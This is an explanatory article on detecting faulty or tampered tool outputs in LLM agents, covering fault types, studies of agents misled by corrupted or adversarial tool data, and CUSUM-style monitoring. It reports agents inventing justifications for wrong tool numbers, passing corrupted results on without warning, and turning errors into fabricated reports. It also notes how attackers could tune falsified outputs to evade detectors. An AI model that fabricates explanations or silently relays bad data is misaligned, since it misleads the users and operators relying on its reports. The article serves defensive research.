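# Detecting stale, delayed or tampered tool outputs in LLM agents

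## What can go wrong with what a tool tells an agent?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works on a task by calling tools, which are ordinary software that reads files, queries databases, fetches web pages or places orders. The model itself produces only text, so the agent relies mostly on tool outputs for information about the current state of the world. These outputs can be old, late, wrong or deliberately altered and still arrive in the expected format with no error message. People who try to detect such outputs use methods from statistical change detection, data validation and cryptography.

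Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for its kit for building agents on Claude models, describes the cycle. The model receives the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. It replies with text, requests for tool calls, or both. The surrounding program runs the tools and adds their results to the conversation, which the model then reads to choose its next step. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. A simple question takes a round or two, while a large coding task can chain dozens of calls. Since each result stays in the conversation, a wrong number from the third call can still affect the tenth.

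### Six faults in one inventory tool

Suppose an agent keeps a shop stocked with one product. Every morning it calls an inventory tool, which returns the product code and the number of pieces on the shelf. If the number is below 40 and no order is open, the agent orders 100 more. The true morning counts from Monday to Friday are 118, 97, 81, 58 and 37. Each fault below starts on Wednesday.

| What the tool does | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Result |
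|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 118 | 97 | 81 | 58 | 37 | Order on Friday morning |
| Stale: reads a copy that runs a day behind | 118 | 97 | 97 | 81 | 58 | No order |
| Delayed: answers arrive in the evening | 118 | 97 | 81 | 58 | 37 | Order on Friday evening, after another day of sales |
| Replayed: Monday's and Tuesday's answers come back | 118 | 97 | 118 | 97 | 118 | No order |
| Frozen: repeats Tuesday's number | 118 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 | No order |
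| Silently wrong: counts one of two storage bins | 118 | 97 | 44 | 31 | 20 | Order on Thursday, with 58 pieces on the shelf |
| Tampered: someone adds a few pieces | 118 | 97 | 84 | 65 | 46 | No order |

Every row passes the usual technical checks. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to software. Under the specification's section on tool calls, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a result carries content and can carry an error flag. A tool may also publish an output schema, a list of fields with their types, which the server must follow and the client should check. But checking types doesn't catch a wrong value of the right type, since 46 and 37 are both valid integers. The error flag covers failures such as a rejected input or a broken service, not a successful read of an outdated copy. An HTTP status code of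 200 likewise means only that the request succeeded. The specification's example schema, for a weather tool, requires temperature, conditions and humidity but has no field for the time of measurement. The standard does include a modification time, as an optional annotation.

A stale output was once true but no longer is. For example, on Friday the agent sees a stock count of 58, which was correct on Thursday. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, name two common causes: database copies that lag behind the original, and other actors who change the same resource. The agent's own actions can also lead to stale outputs. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes "delayed visibility", in which a change succeeds but a read shortly afterwards still returns the old state. An agent that has just placed an order, looks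 for it and finds nothing may well order again. Sometimes the output contains a clue that it is stale. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, a workbench for injecting tool faults, asked agents for India's current population and replaced the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census count of 1.21 billion. The only sign that the number was old was the response's year field.

Staleness does not always matter, though. On Wednesday the lagging copy gives 97 instead of 81, but the right decision is the same for both. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a data snapshot that an agent is trying to promote. A routine audit and a failed validation both raise the snapshot's version number, but only the failed validation makes promotion unsafe. A check that stops the agent at every version change would therefore stop it unnecessarily after a routine audit.

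A delayed output occurs when the tool reads the current value but the answer reaches the agent late. The agent sees 37, which was correct when the tool read it, and has no reason to suspect a problem unless it compares the time of the reading with the time of arrival. Even when the tool responds promptly, there is some delay because the model needs time to decide. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), which studies agents that operate a web browser, reports that seconds, and sometimes longer, pass between looking at a page and acting on it, while the page keeps changing. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines it for agents as the gap between the step that reads a state and the later step that acts on it.

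A replayed output is a genuine earlier output that arrives as the answer to a new call. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a broken binding, because the result belongs to the task and state that produced it, not the ones in which the agent now reads it. In the paper's example, an agent asked to cancel order 2941 receives the status of order 1837 from a separate task and cancels order 1837. Checking the result for alterations would not catch the replay, because the text is unchanged. An adversary can cause a replay, but so can a cache, a message queue that delivers twice, or a recovery routine after a crash. The paper cites a production report of state leaking between conversations in LangGraph.js, a framework for building agents, and a vulnerability in MCP's TypeScript software kit that could send correct responses to the wrong client.

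A frozen tool returns the same value every time, typically because it has lost its connection to its source and keeps returning the last value it received. A single frozen output looks exactly like a stale one, and only a run of identical outputs, such as stock counts of 97, 97, 97, distinguishes the two. Even that is weak evidence, since a working tool returns the same run when nobody buys the product.

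A silently wrong output may never have been true. In the table, the query returns the rows for only one of the two bins, so the agent sees a low but believable count. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), a truncated read returned half of the rows of sales data, and an agent reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars instead of 48,750. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, corrupted outputs by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field, always keeping the type and shape, and found that agents reacted to these faults much less often than to explicit errors. Checking that values fall within a plausible range can catch some of these faults, but it would not catch the one that opens *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026), where a tool asked for the store with the highest revenue returns the correct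 amount, 450,000 dollars, with the name of the wrong store.

Tampering means someone alters the output between the source and the agent. In the last row, someone who wants the shelf to run empty adds 3, 7 and then 9 pieces to the count. The reported numbers fall by 13, 19 and 19 a day, which looks like an ordinary week of sales.

### False data, hidden instructions and attackers

None of these outputs contains a command, which distinguishes them from prompt injection, where an attacker plants an instruction in a web page or tool output and the model obeys it. In the agent security survey *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) attribute injection mainly to a failure to separate directives from data, and they list abnormal perception and tool-calling failures as separate threats with other main causes. Mazumder and Lia also score the two problems differently, passing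 an agent on injection if it does not carry out the hidden instruction and on false claims if it does not repeat the invented fact. A filter that strips commands from tool outputs would leave the number 46 unchanged. When the output is altered in transit, however, both problems have the same remedy, because proof of exactly what the source sent would expose either an inserted sentence or a changed digit.

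An accidental fault and an attack can lead the agent to place the same wrong order, but the attack can be much harder to detect. A lost database row often produces a number that looks odd to anyone who knows the shop's sales history. An attacker can study that history and pick values that fit it, or use any of the other faults, for instance by replaying a genuine record. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* compares agents with fighter pilots, for whom the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Interfering with a pilot's instruments required physical access, whereas an agent that reads the open web takes its observations from sources that an adversary may control. A test's good record on accidental faults therefore doesn't show that it will catch an attacker who knows the test.

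### The vocabulary of detection

Let sₜ be the true state of the world at call t and h(sₜ) the output that a healthy tool would give. The output that the agent receives is then

oₜ = h(sₜ) + fₜ

where fₜ is the fault, equal to zero as long as the tool is healthy. The first call with a degraded or altered output is the onset, Wednesday in the table. On Friday f is 21 for the stale tool (58 instead of 37), 60 for the frozen one, −17 for the silently wrong one and 9 for the tampered one. For the delayed tool f is zero at the moment of reading, and the error is the difference between the state then and the state on arrival. Where outputs are names or text, subtraction has no meaning, and Tao and Yin use a more general form in which the altered output is a function of the tool, its input, the true output and the settings of the corruption.

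The agent receives oₜ and has no direct access to either sₜ or fₜ. To judge the output it needs an expectation, and whatever supplies one is the predictor: a formula, a separate statistical model, or the agent's own language model. The residual is the difference between the received and the expected output or, for text, some other score of how surprising the received output is. A crude predictor for the shop is yesterday's reported number minus 20. It gives these residuals:

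| Tool | Wed | Thu | Fri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | +4 | −3 | −1 |
| Stale | +20 | +4 | −3 |
| Replayed | +41 | −1 | +41 |
| Frozen | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| Silently wrong | −33 | +7 | +9 |
| Tampered | +7 | +1 | +1 |

The delayed tool returns the same numbers as the healthy one, so its residuals are the same. The stale tool's residual stands out only on the day the lag begins. By Friday its output is 21 pieces too high, but its residual is −3, because the predictor starts from the tool's earlier output, which is equally outdated.

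Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever the residual is more than 10 in either direction. It catches four of the faults on Wednesday but doesn't detect the tampering or the delay all week, so those two are missed faults. A limit of 6 would also catch the tampering, but it would raise an alarm on a healthy day with 28 sales, when the residual is −8. An alarm when nothing is wrong with the tool is a false alarm. Requiring two large residuals in a row would prevent a single busy day from raising an alarm. The monitor would then catch the frozen tool on Thursday, one call after onset, and this gap between onset and alarm is the detection delay. However, it would miss the stale, replayed and silently wrong tools, because their residuals never exceed 10 twice in a row.

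Working monitors have the same parts. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) fits a predictor only on healthy runs, uses it to forecast a numerical summary of the agent's next step, and scales the forecast error by its usual size. The alarm sounds at the first step where the accumulated score passes a threshold. Dubey sets that threshold using separate healthy runs, so that only a chosen share of them would trigger the alarm. Comparing detectors' delays requires a limit on false alarms, since a detector that always sounds has no delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which looks for the point where a model's generated text turns false, sets all its detectors to the same false-alarm rate before measuring the delay from onset to alarm. It assigns the longest possible delay to any detector that misses the onset or fires before it.

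### Three explanations of a surprising output

Suppose the tool returns 5 on Friday, but the predictor gives 38. The query may have missed some rows, with 37 pieces still on the shelf. A wholesale customer may have bought most of the stock on Thursday. Or nothing unusual may have happened, because the shop always sells about fifty pieces on the day before a public holiday, and the predictor subtracts 20 every day, ignoring holidays.

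Write mₜ for the best forecast that anyone could have made from the past, and pₜ for the forecast that the predictor did make. The residual splits into three parts:

oₜ − pₜ = (oₜ − h(sₜ)) + (h(sₜ) − mₜ) + (mₜ − pₜ)

The first bracket is the fault in the tool, the second is what changed in the world (including ordinary chance), and the third is the predictor's own error. The agent sees only their sum, here −33. If the tool is at fault, the agent should disregard the number and find another source. If the world has changed, the number is important new information, and the agent should order at once. If the expectation was wrong, the agent should order and also correct the predictor.

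Agents get this wrong even when their tools report accurately. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 227 tasks in which the environment changes partway through, as when ticket prices move while an agent is booking a flight. The agents' recurring errors included acting on the outdated state and misdiagnosing what had triggered the change. Calling the same tool again can rule out a passing glitch, but a lasting fault and a lasting change in sales can produce the same run of numbers. To tell those two apart, the agent needs outside evidence, such as a count from a second source or a trustworthy record of when and where the number originated.

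## Do agents notice bad tool outputs unaided?

Agents notice some bad tool outputs without help, mainly those that are empty or obviously irrelevant, but they usually accept a wrong output that reads well. Researchers test this by corrupting what a tool returns, with no separate program checking the outputs. The agent may question the output in its reasoning, refuse to use it, or warn the user, and it can do any one of these without the others.

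In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), 14 models used a web search, a code executor and a second language model acting as an assistant, all of which returned corrupted results. For each tool, the models adopted the corrupted result more than a third of the time on average, and for web search they did so 68.0 percent of the time. They often made extra tool calls, questioned the result in their reasoning and even stated the correct answer, but still passed the corrupted content on to the user, rarely with a warning.

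### A broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test of this gap between spotting an error and overriding it. They generated 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and gave five models each problem with an answer from a broken calculator. The calculator changed a digit, added or dropped digits, or flipped the sign, so that (2 + 3) × 5 came out as 21, 205 or −25. The models were free to ignore the tool and work out the answer themselves, but they often copied the wrong number and invented a justification for it. Their accuracy fell by up to 47 percent below their best without a tool.

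Sun and colleagues then gave the models an easier task. They mixed the 300 wrong answers with 300 correct ones and asked the models only to accept or reject each one. The table compares results on the two tasks when the prompts included no warning or request for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Correct answers with the broken calculator (%) | Correct accept-or-reject decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
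| GPT-3.5 | 23 | 79 |
| GPT-4 | 76 | 92 |
| Command-R | 16 | 62 |
| Command-R+ | 57 | 83 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 84 | 92 |

Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since random guessing gets half of the accept-or-reject decisions right but almost none of the sums. Command-R's 62 percent is therefore not far above chance. GPT-3.5's 79 percent is well above it, so the model could recognise many wrong answers it would otherwise have repeated.

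A short warning that the tool can be wrong, with a request to check its output, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the sums from 23 to 53 percent, but Command-R's fell from 16 to 14 percent. In the accept-or-reject task, warnings made the smaller models reject more outputs, so they caught more faults but also rejected many correct outputs.

The models were better at noticing errors that changed many characters than errors that were numerically large. Their rejection rates all dropped sharply for answers above a million. They also caught more errors on problems they could solve alone, although the larger models rejected most wrong answers even on problems they had failed. Arithmetic is a favourable case because the correct answer follows from the question. An agent that asks how many pieces are on the shelf can't work out from the request whether the answer should be 37 or 46.

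Sun and colleagues also tested naturally occurring errors in the outputs of a simulated household robot's object detector and action planner. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to decide from an image and a description of the task whether to accept each output. With no warning, GPT-4o scored 43 out of 100 on the planner's outputs, measured by F1, which penalises both missed faults and false alarms. Asking it to reason step by step and giving it a list of likely failures raised the score to 60. The test sets were small, with 490 planner outputs and 214 detector outputs.

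### When a bad tool is worse than none

A fall in accuracy shows that corrupted outputs do harm, but not whether the agent would have done better with no information from the tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the prompt, available actions and eight-step limit the same and varying only whether tool calls returned faithful evidence, misleading evidence or none.

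Most of their tests used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. Its F1 score measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer. They also used FEVER, where the agent checks a claim against evidence and the score is the percentage of correct labels. In the main corrupted condition, "shuffled", each search returned paragraphs from pages other than those requested.

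| Task | Model | No evidence | Faithful evidence | Shuffled evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (F1) | Qwen2.5-3B | 11.4 | 42.1 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA (F1) | Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3 | 44.8 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA (F1) | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9 | 39.1 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA (F1) | GPT-4o | 52.7 | 65.8 | 2.8 |
| FEVER (accuracy, %) | Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 | 84.2 | 11.0 |
| FEVER (accuracy, %) | Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5 | 68.2 | 3.1 |

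The HotpotQA rows use 300 questions for the small models and 100 for GPT-4o, and the FEVER rows use 292 claims. In every row, the models did worse with bad evidence than with none. The drop was most striking for GPT-4o, which could answer at least half of the questions from memory but lost nearly all of that accuracy when the searches returned the wrong paragraphs.

However, a score near zero doesn't prove that the agent relied on the irrelevant paragraphs, because an agent that recognized them as irrelevant and declined to answer would get the same score. Two other conditions used more plausible bad outputs. When the searches could return only pages on related subjects that did not contain the answer, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, compared with 22.3 with no evidence. In a pilot with 100 school arithmetic problems, the same model's accuracy fell from 83 to 14 percent when the calculator's results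 were off by roughly 10 percent, compared with 52 percent with no feedback. The calculator always returned a definite wrong number, so abstention is a less likely explanation for that drop.

How long the fault lasts matters a great deal. When only the first search was wrong, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, close to its result with faithful evidence. GPT-4o was also much more robust to a single bad result than to a series of them. A brief fault may therefore do little damage even if undetected, while a persistent one can ruin the whole run.

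Zhang and colleagues tested whether the first step of a run predicts failure. They trained a simple classifier on features of that step, such as the words shared by the question and the returned page. Its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen failing run as more likely to fail than a randomly chosen successful one, was 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC fell to 0.516 on Qwen2.5-7B runs that began with a wrong result and then received good ones. Qwen2.5-7B also hedged more in the first step of runs that went on to fail, so its expressions of doubt did not show that it would reject bad evidence.

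Telling the agents that feedback might be unreliable produced only modest gains. Zhang and colleagues also tried a filter that accepted a result only if repeated queries gave similar answers. With Qwen2.5-7B and heavy corruption, the filter rejected nearly all the bad results and let through no measurable number of them. The agent's answers still improved only a little, because it had to rely on its memory once the filter had removed the evidence. Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 2.9 on HotpotQA with no evidence, gave worse answers with the filter than without it.

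### Correct answers after a bad output

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (ICML 2026) reports a much more encouraging result. Its experiments took successful HotpotQA runs, replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with uncorrupted tools. There were 3,175 such runs, covering three models and six kinds of corruption, and 87.5 percent of the judged runs still reached the correct answer. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the condition, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71 to 78 percent.

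In 54.8 percent of the judged runs, the agent reached the correct answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. In about another 33 percent, it reached the correct answer and acknowledged the error. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence, but usually failed to notice wrong evidence that was fluently written.

An agent may recover silently because it noticed the error but didn't mention it, because later evidence outweighed the error, or because the model already knew the answer. The last is quite plausible on HotpotQA, where GPT-4o does well even without evidence. Recovery was also more likely because every run came from a question that the agent had already answered correctly once. Whatever the cause, an agent that recovers silently doesn't alert anyone that the tool is broken, and the next agent to call that tool gets the same bad output, perhaps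 on a question whose answer it doesn't know.

Recovery is less common when the answer exists only in the tool's data. Kaynar and colleagues ran four agents on tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and injected faults into 2,100 runs. The agents recovered correctly in 19 to 68 percent of runs, and 6 to 26 percent ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. The agent typically accepted the faulty data the first time it saw them, without retrying or flagging anything, and based the rest of its answer on them. Much of the difference from HotpotQA is probably because a model can't have memorised the sales figures in a test database.

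Errors that tools make on their own seem to do less harm than errors that researchers design. *ToolGate* (2026) examined agents that use tools to answer questions about images. Each agent had to give an answer just before and just after a tool call. In 309 calls, the first answer was correct but the tool's output was wrong, and the second answer was wrong in 43 of these (13.9 percent). This figure is approximate because another model judged whether each output was right.

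These overwritten answers are hard to avoid just by trusting tools less. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the same readiness to revise that corrects weak guesses can also replace strong correct answers. Suppose a model always defers to a tool that is right 70 percent of the time. Its accuracy falls by 20 points on questions it would get right 90 percent of the time on its own, but rises by 30 points on questions it would get right only 40 percent of the time.

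### Tools under an attacker's control

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, studied deliberate deception. Their test program, POTEMKIN, sits between an agent and its tools and alters the tools' responses. The altered responses contain false evidence instead of commands, and the agent's instructions stay the same. In one set of tests, agents retrieved ten passages, of which one, three or five were false, and then judged whether claims were true.

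They measured the drift rate, which is the share of wrong verdicts among runs where the agent gave one. If an agent sees 100 claims, abstains on 20 and gets 32 of the other 80 wrong, its drift rate is 32/80, or 40 percent. Unlike the HotpotQA score, the drift rate doesn't count an abstention as a failure.

Without interference, the five original agents were wrong 7.9 percent of the time. One false passage in ten raised the drift rate to 40.2 percent, three raised it to 55.8 percent, and five to 57.9 percent. False text misled the agents more easily when its tone was neutral and news-like than when it sounded scholarly or like a rumour. The agents' suspicion seems to depend partly on how a text sounds, which is consistent with the finding that fluent wrong evidence goes unnoticed.

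The original agents included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Zhan and colleagues repeated part of the test on newer models, using 100 scenarios per model and making half of the passages false.

| Model | Drift rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4 |

The average fell from 58.4 to 42.5 percent, which is progress, but the best model still gave a wrong verdict about one time in four.

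Improvement on false claims did not carry over to another kind of deception. Zhan and colleagues also planted fake papers in a citation database, arranged so that an agent following references would go in circles. The newer models entered these loops in 72.7 percent of runs on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant to false passages, did so in 58 percent. Llama-3-70B, an older model, had a rate of only 5.6 percent, but just 8 of its 450 runs used the tools enough to count as a test, and 7 of those 8 entered a loop. A low failure rate is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report how often the agent read the corrupted output.

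*AgentAbstain* (July 2026), which tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, provides some evidence on later models. In one case, none of eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, pointed out that the records they were given were spatially impossible. Some called a verification tool that compared only the times, and took its approval as confirmation of everything. Others made up an explanation, such as "likely in transit". Yet when a tool they needed was missing, the three models named here all recognised this and did not substitute an unsuitable one. One case can't establish an error rate, but the contrast matches Kraishan's finding that agents react to explicit errors much more often than to quiet ones. There is little published evidence so far on models released after July 2026.

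### Good rankings, unsuitable advice

Bad outputs can also go unnoticed because the quality score that operators watch doesn't change. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) replayed investment conversations with ten users, each with 23 decisions, once with accurate market data and once with corrupted data. At each step the agent recommended three to five stocks from a list of ten. The main corruption reversed the risk scale, which runs from 1 for defensive stocks to 5 for speculative ones, so Tesla's 5 appeared as a 1. It also altered other figures and the news headlines to match. The study tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

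The standard score for such lists, called NDCG, gives each stock a relevance grade, divides the grade of the stock in position k by log₂(k + 1), adds up the results and compares the total with that of the best possible list. Take a list with grades 3, 2 and 1. Its total is

3/1 + 2/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.76

If a speculative stock that also has grade 3 replaces the top stock, the total is still 4.76, even if the client asked for low risk, because the grades are the same for every client. This is roughly what happened in the experiment. Depending on the model, the score with corrupted data was 0.99 to 1.25 times the score with accurate data, while 65 to 93 percent of turns contained at least one stock that was too risky for the client.

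The corruption accounts for only some of this bad advice. Even when the data were accurate, 46 to 78 percent of turns contained an unsuitable stock, partly because the agents had only ten stocks to choose from. A version of the score that gives unsuitable stocks a grade of zero measures the effect of corruption more clearly. In the example, the second list would then total 1.76, or 0.37 of the best safe list's total if the original three stocks are the best safe choices. On this version, corrupted data lowered the seven models' scores by 26 to 49 percent.

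Wu and colleagues searched the agents' text in 1,563 corrupted turns and found no turn in which an agent explicitly questioned the reliability of the data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did detect the reversed scale in about 5 of 230 turns, but each time it accepted the tool's figures over its own knowledge. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such agents are supposed to ground their recommendations in the tool's data.

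Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had the highest share of unsuitable turns, 92.6 percent, though it had resisted false passages best in POTEMKIN. At least half of the passages in POTEMKIN were genuine, so the agent could compare them, whereas the investment agent had only one source of risk scores, and the corrupted headlines agreed with it. A model that follows its sources closely may therefore do well in POTEMKIN but badly in the investment test.

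The paper also reports that biased headlines alone, with all the numbers intact, changed Claude's recommendations by 0.176 on a scale from 0 to 1. This evidence is weaker, because the recommendations of the commercially hosted models differed by 0.174 to 0.230 between two runs of the same model on accurate data. The headline effect is therefore hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The full corruption changed Claude's recommendations by 0.384, which is clearly more than that variation.

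Wu and colleagues also find that reversed data and randomly shuffled data shift the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 12B, in different directions. They interpret this as a sign that the model registers the manipulation but doesn't act on it. The difference may instead arise because the reversed and shuffled tables contain different numbers.

### Silent failures in a working system

All of these experiments use faults that researchers chose. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wei Wu, 2026) records faults that arose on their own in a system Wu operates, a personal assistant in daily use that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner by chat. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator stayed green. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 further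 checks, but a person discovered roughly 70 percent of the failures by reading the output, for instance by noticing that a daily digest looked shallow.

Most of the incidents were ordinary software and deployment faults. In four of them, the system turned bad input or a failed step into a believable report. For example, a logging mistake put the text of an HTTP 400 error where research notes should have been in a language model's input. The model wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the assistant delivered it as a routine digest. The 60-day backup failure lasted so long partly because the operating system was also blocking the diagnostic tools. They returned nothing, and the pipeline recorded the empty output as normal. An inventory tool that returns an empty list because it lacks permission to read the database could mislead the shop's agent in the same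 way.

The 70 percent is a rough share from a single system, and Wu and an AI assistant classified the incidents themselves. The collection also leaves out faults that tests caught before they could become silent incidents, and faults that nobody has found yet. It therefore can't show how often agents fail silently in general, but it does show that a system can pass a large set of tests and still produce false output for weeks. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would have fully caught none of them, while the checks added afterwards would have substantially blocked a repeat of 13.

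A follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), tried to automate the reading. Five fixed rules look for signs seen in past incidents, such as error codes in a text meant for the user. If a rule fires, a language model judges the text, and the program discards any fault the model reports without quoting the text word for word. In offline tests, the rules alone caught all 6 known cases and raised no false alarms on 4 sound texts, but they missed all 4 cases of kinds they weren't written for. Wu also reviewed 24 recorded incidents and concluded that 16 left no sign in the delivered text that a reader could find, as when a job never ran.

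The live test settled little because the checker raised no alarms over 12 observed days in full operation. Wu therefore reports its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) as undefined. There may have been no problems to detect, or the checker may have missed them.

The checker also had ten silent failures during development. In one, the program passed it only the first 2,000 characters of an intact text, with no error message, and the checker confidently reported that the text itself was truncated.

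## How does sequential change detection work?

Sequential change detection adds up evidence from successive tool calls and raises an alarm once there is enough. This helps because a single bad output from a degraded tool is often hard to tell from a healthy one, while a long series of slightly odd outputs is unlikely to be chance. The detector needs a number from each call, such as a residual or the result of a simple check, and some knowledge of how that number behaves while the tool is healthy.

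### Testing each call separately

Suppose an agent reads the outdoor temperature from a weather tool, and a monitor subtracts an independent forecast from each reading. While the tool works correctly, these residuals follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one degree. Then a fault makes every reading one degree too high.

If the monitor raises an alarm whenever a residual exceeds 3.09 degrees, a healthy tool causes one false alarm in 1,000 calls. When the tool has a one-degree error, the residual exceeds the limit on only 1.8 percent of calls, so detection takes 55 calls on average. Detecting a half-degree error takes more than 200. Lowering the limit to 1.64 degrees cuts the delay for the one-degree error to about four calls, but a healthy tool then causes a false alarm every 20 calls.

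Quality engineers call this one-call rule a Shewhart chart. For a given rate of false alarms, no other rule is more likely to catch a change on the first observation after it occurs. However, the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that the rule loses information because it ignores earlier observations.

### From probabilities to a running sum

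Now take a monitor that only records whether each output passes or fails some check. The check fails on 2 percent of calls to a healthy tool and on 30 percent of calls to a degraded one. A failure is therefore 0.30/0.02 = 15 times as likely if the tool has degraded, and a pass is 0.70/0.98 = 0.71 times as likely. These numbers are likelihood ratios. For independent calls they multiply, so their logarithms add up. If f₀(x) is the probability of result x from a healthy tool and f₁(x) its probability from a degraded one, the log-likelihood ratio is

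ℓ(x) = ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

A failure adds 2.71 and a pass subtracts 0.34.

Simply adding these values from the first day would work badly. A healthy tool lowers the total by 0.276 per call on average, so after 1,000 healthy calls it stands near −276, and a degraded tool would need almost 500 calls just to bring it back to zero. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, prevents this by never letting the total fall below zero:

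S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + ℓ(xₜ)), with S(0) = 0

The alarm sounds when S(t) reaches a threshold h. Xie and colleagues show that this rule amounts to searching over all possible onsets. At every call, S(t) is the total evidence for a change since the starting point that makes that total largest.

Let h be ln 1000, or 6.91. Two failures in a row bring the sum from zero to 5.42, which is still below h. A third brings it to 8.12 and raises the alarm. The third failure still raises the alarm if up to three passes fall between it and the first, since three passes subtract only 1.01 in total.

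### False alarms and delay

CUSUM guarantees an average run length of at least e^h, here 1,000 healthy calls before a false alarm. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give a short proof that makes sense as a series of bets. Before each call, a gambler stakes a new euro on the tool having degraded. That call and every later one multiply the stake by the likelihood ratio, 15 for a failure and 0.714 for a pass. If the tool is healthy, the bet is fair, because

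0.02 × 15 + 0.98 × 0.714 = 1

On average, the gambler therefore holds as much money as they have staked, even if the results determine when they stop. CUSUM raises an alarm when any single bet reaches 1,000 euros. All the bets together are then worth at least 1,000 euros, so the gambler must have staked at least that much on average. Since they stake one euro per call, the alarm comes after at least 1,000 calls on average.

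The bound can be loose. For this check, accounting for every path the sum can take gives an actual average of about 10,000 healthy calls before a false alarm. False alarms can also come well before the average. Their waiting times are roughly exponential, so with an average of exactly 1,000 calls, about one healthy tool in ten would cause an alarm within its first 100 calls.

The delay depends on how much evidence a degraded call supplies on average. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from f₀ to f₁:

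D(f₁‖f₀) = Σ f₁(x) ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

In the example it is 0.30 × 2.708 − 0.70 × 0.336 = 0.577. If the sum has to rise by 6.91 and gains 0.577 per call, the expected delay is

h / D = 6.91 / 0.577 ≈ 12 calls

The exact average delay, starting from a sum of zero, is 12.4 calls. For the weather tool, where an error of μ standard deviations gives D = μ²/2, the same threshold gives a delay of about 14 calls for a one-degree error and 55 for a half-degree error. The strict one-call rule took 55 calls for the one-degree error and more than 200 for the half-degree error.

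Greater protection from false alarms adds fairly little delay, because the guaranteed run length grows exponentially with h while the delay grows only in proportion to h. Raising the guarantee from 1,000 to 1,000,000 calls doubles the delay to 24 calls.

The British statistician E. S. Page proposed CUSUM in 1954 as a practical rule. In 1971 Gary Lorden studied the worst-case delay, which is the longest average delay over all onset times and all possible observations before the onset. He found that a detector with a long average run length γ can't have a worst-case delay much below ln(γ)/D, and that CUSUM approaches this limit as γ grows. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) credits this result to Moustakides and to a 1990 paper by Ya'acov Ritov. Their proofs assume independent observations with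 known distributions before and after the change.

The second distribution is usually a guess. Suppose the fault raises the failure rate to only 10 percent, but the detector assumes 30 percent. The sum then changes by −0.03 per call on average, so the alarm sounds only after a chance cluster of failures, which takes about 90 calls. If exactly every tenth call failed, the alarm would never sound, because the nine passes between failures would cancel out each one. An attacker who knows the detector's settings could exploit this.

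### Bets that need less knowledge

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure uses the total value of the gambler's bets where CUSUM uses the best one:

R(t) = (1 + R(t−1)) × f₁(xₜ) / f₀(xₜ), with R(0) = 0

Raising the alarm at R = 1,000 also guarantees an average of at least 1,000 healthy calls before a false alarm, by the same argument. The total is never smaller than the best single bet, so Shiryaev–Roberts never raises its alarm later than CUSUM when their thresholds are equal. In the table, both detectors have just processed a long run of passes.

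| Result of the check | CUSUM, alarm at 6.91 | Shiryaev–Roberts, alarm at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 2.71 | 52.5 |
| Fail | 5.42 | 802.5 |
| Pass | 5.08 | 573.9 |
| Pass | 4.74 | 410.7 |
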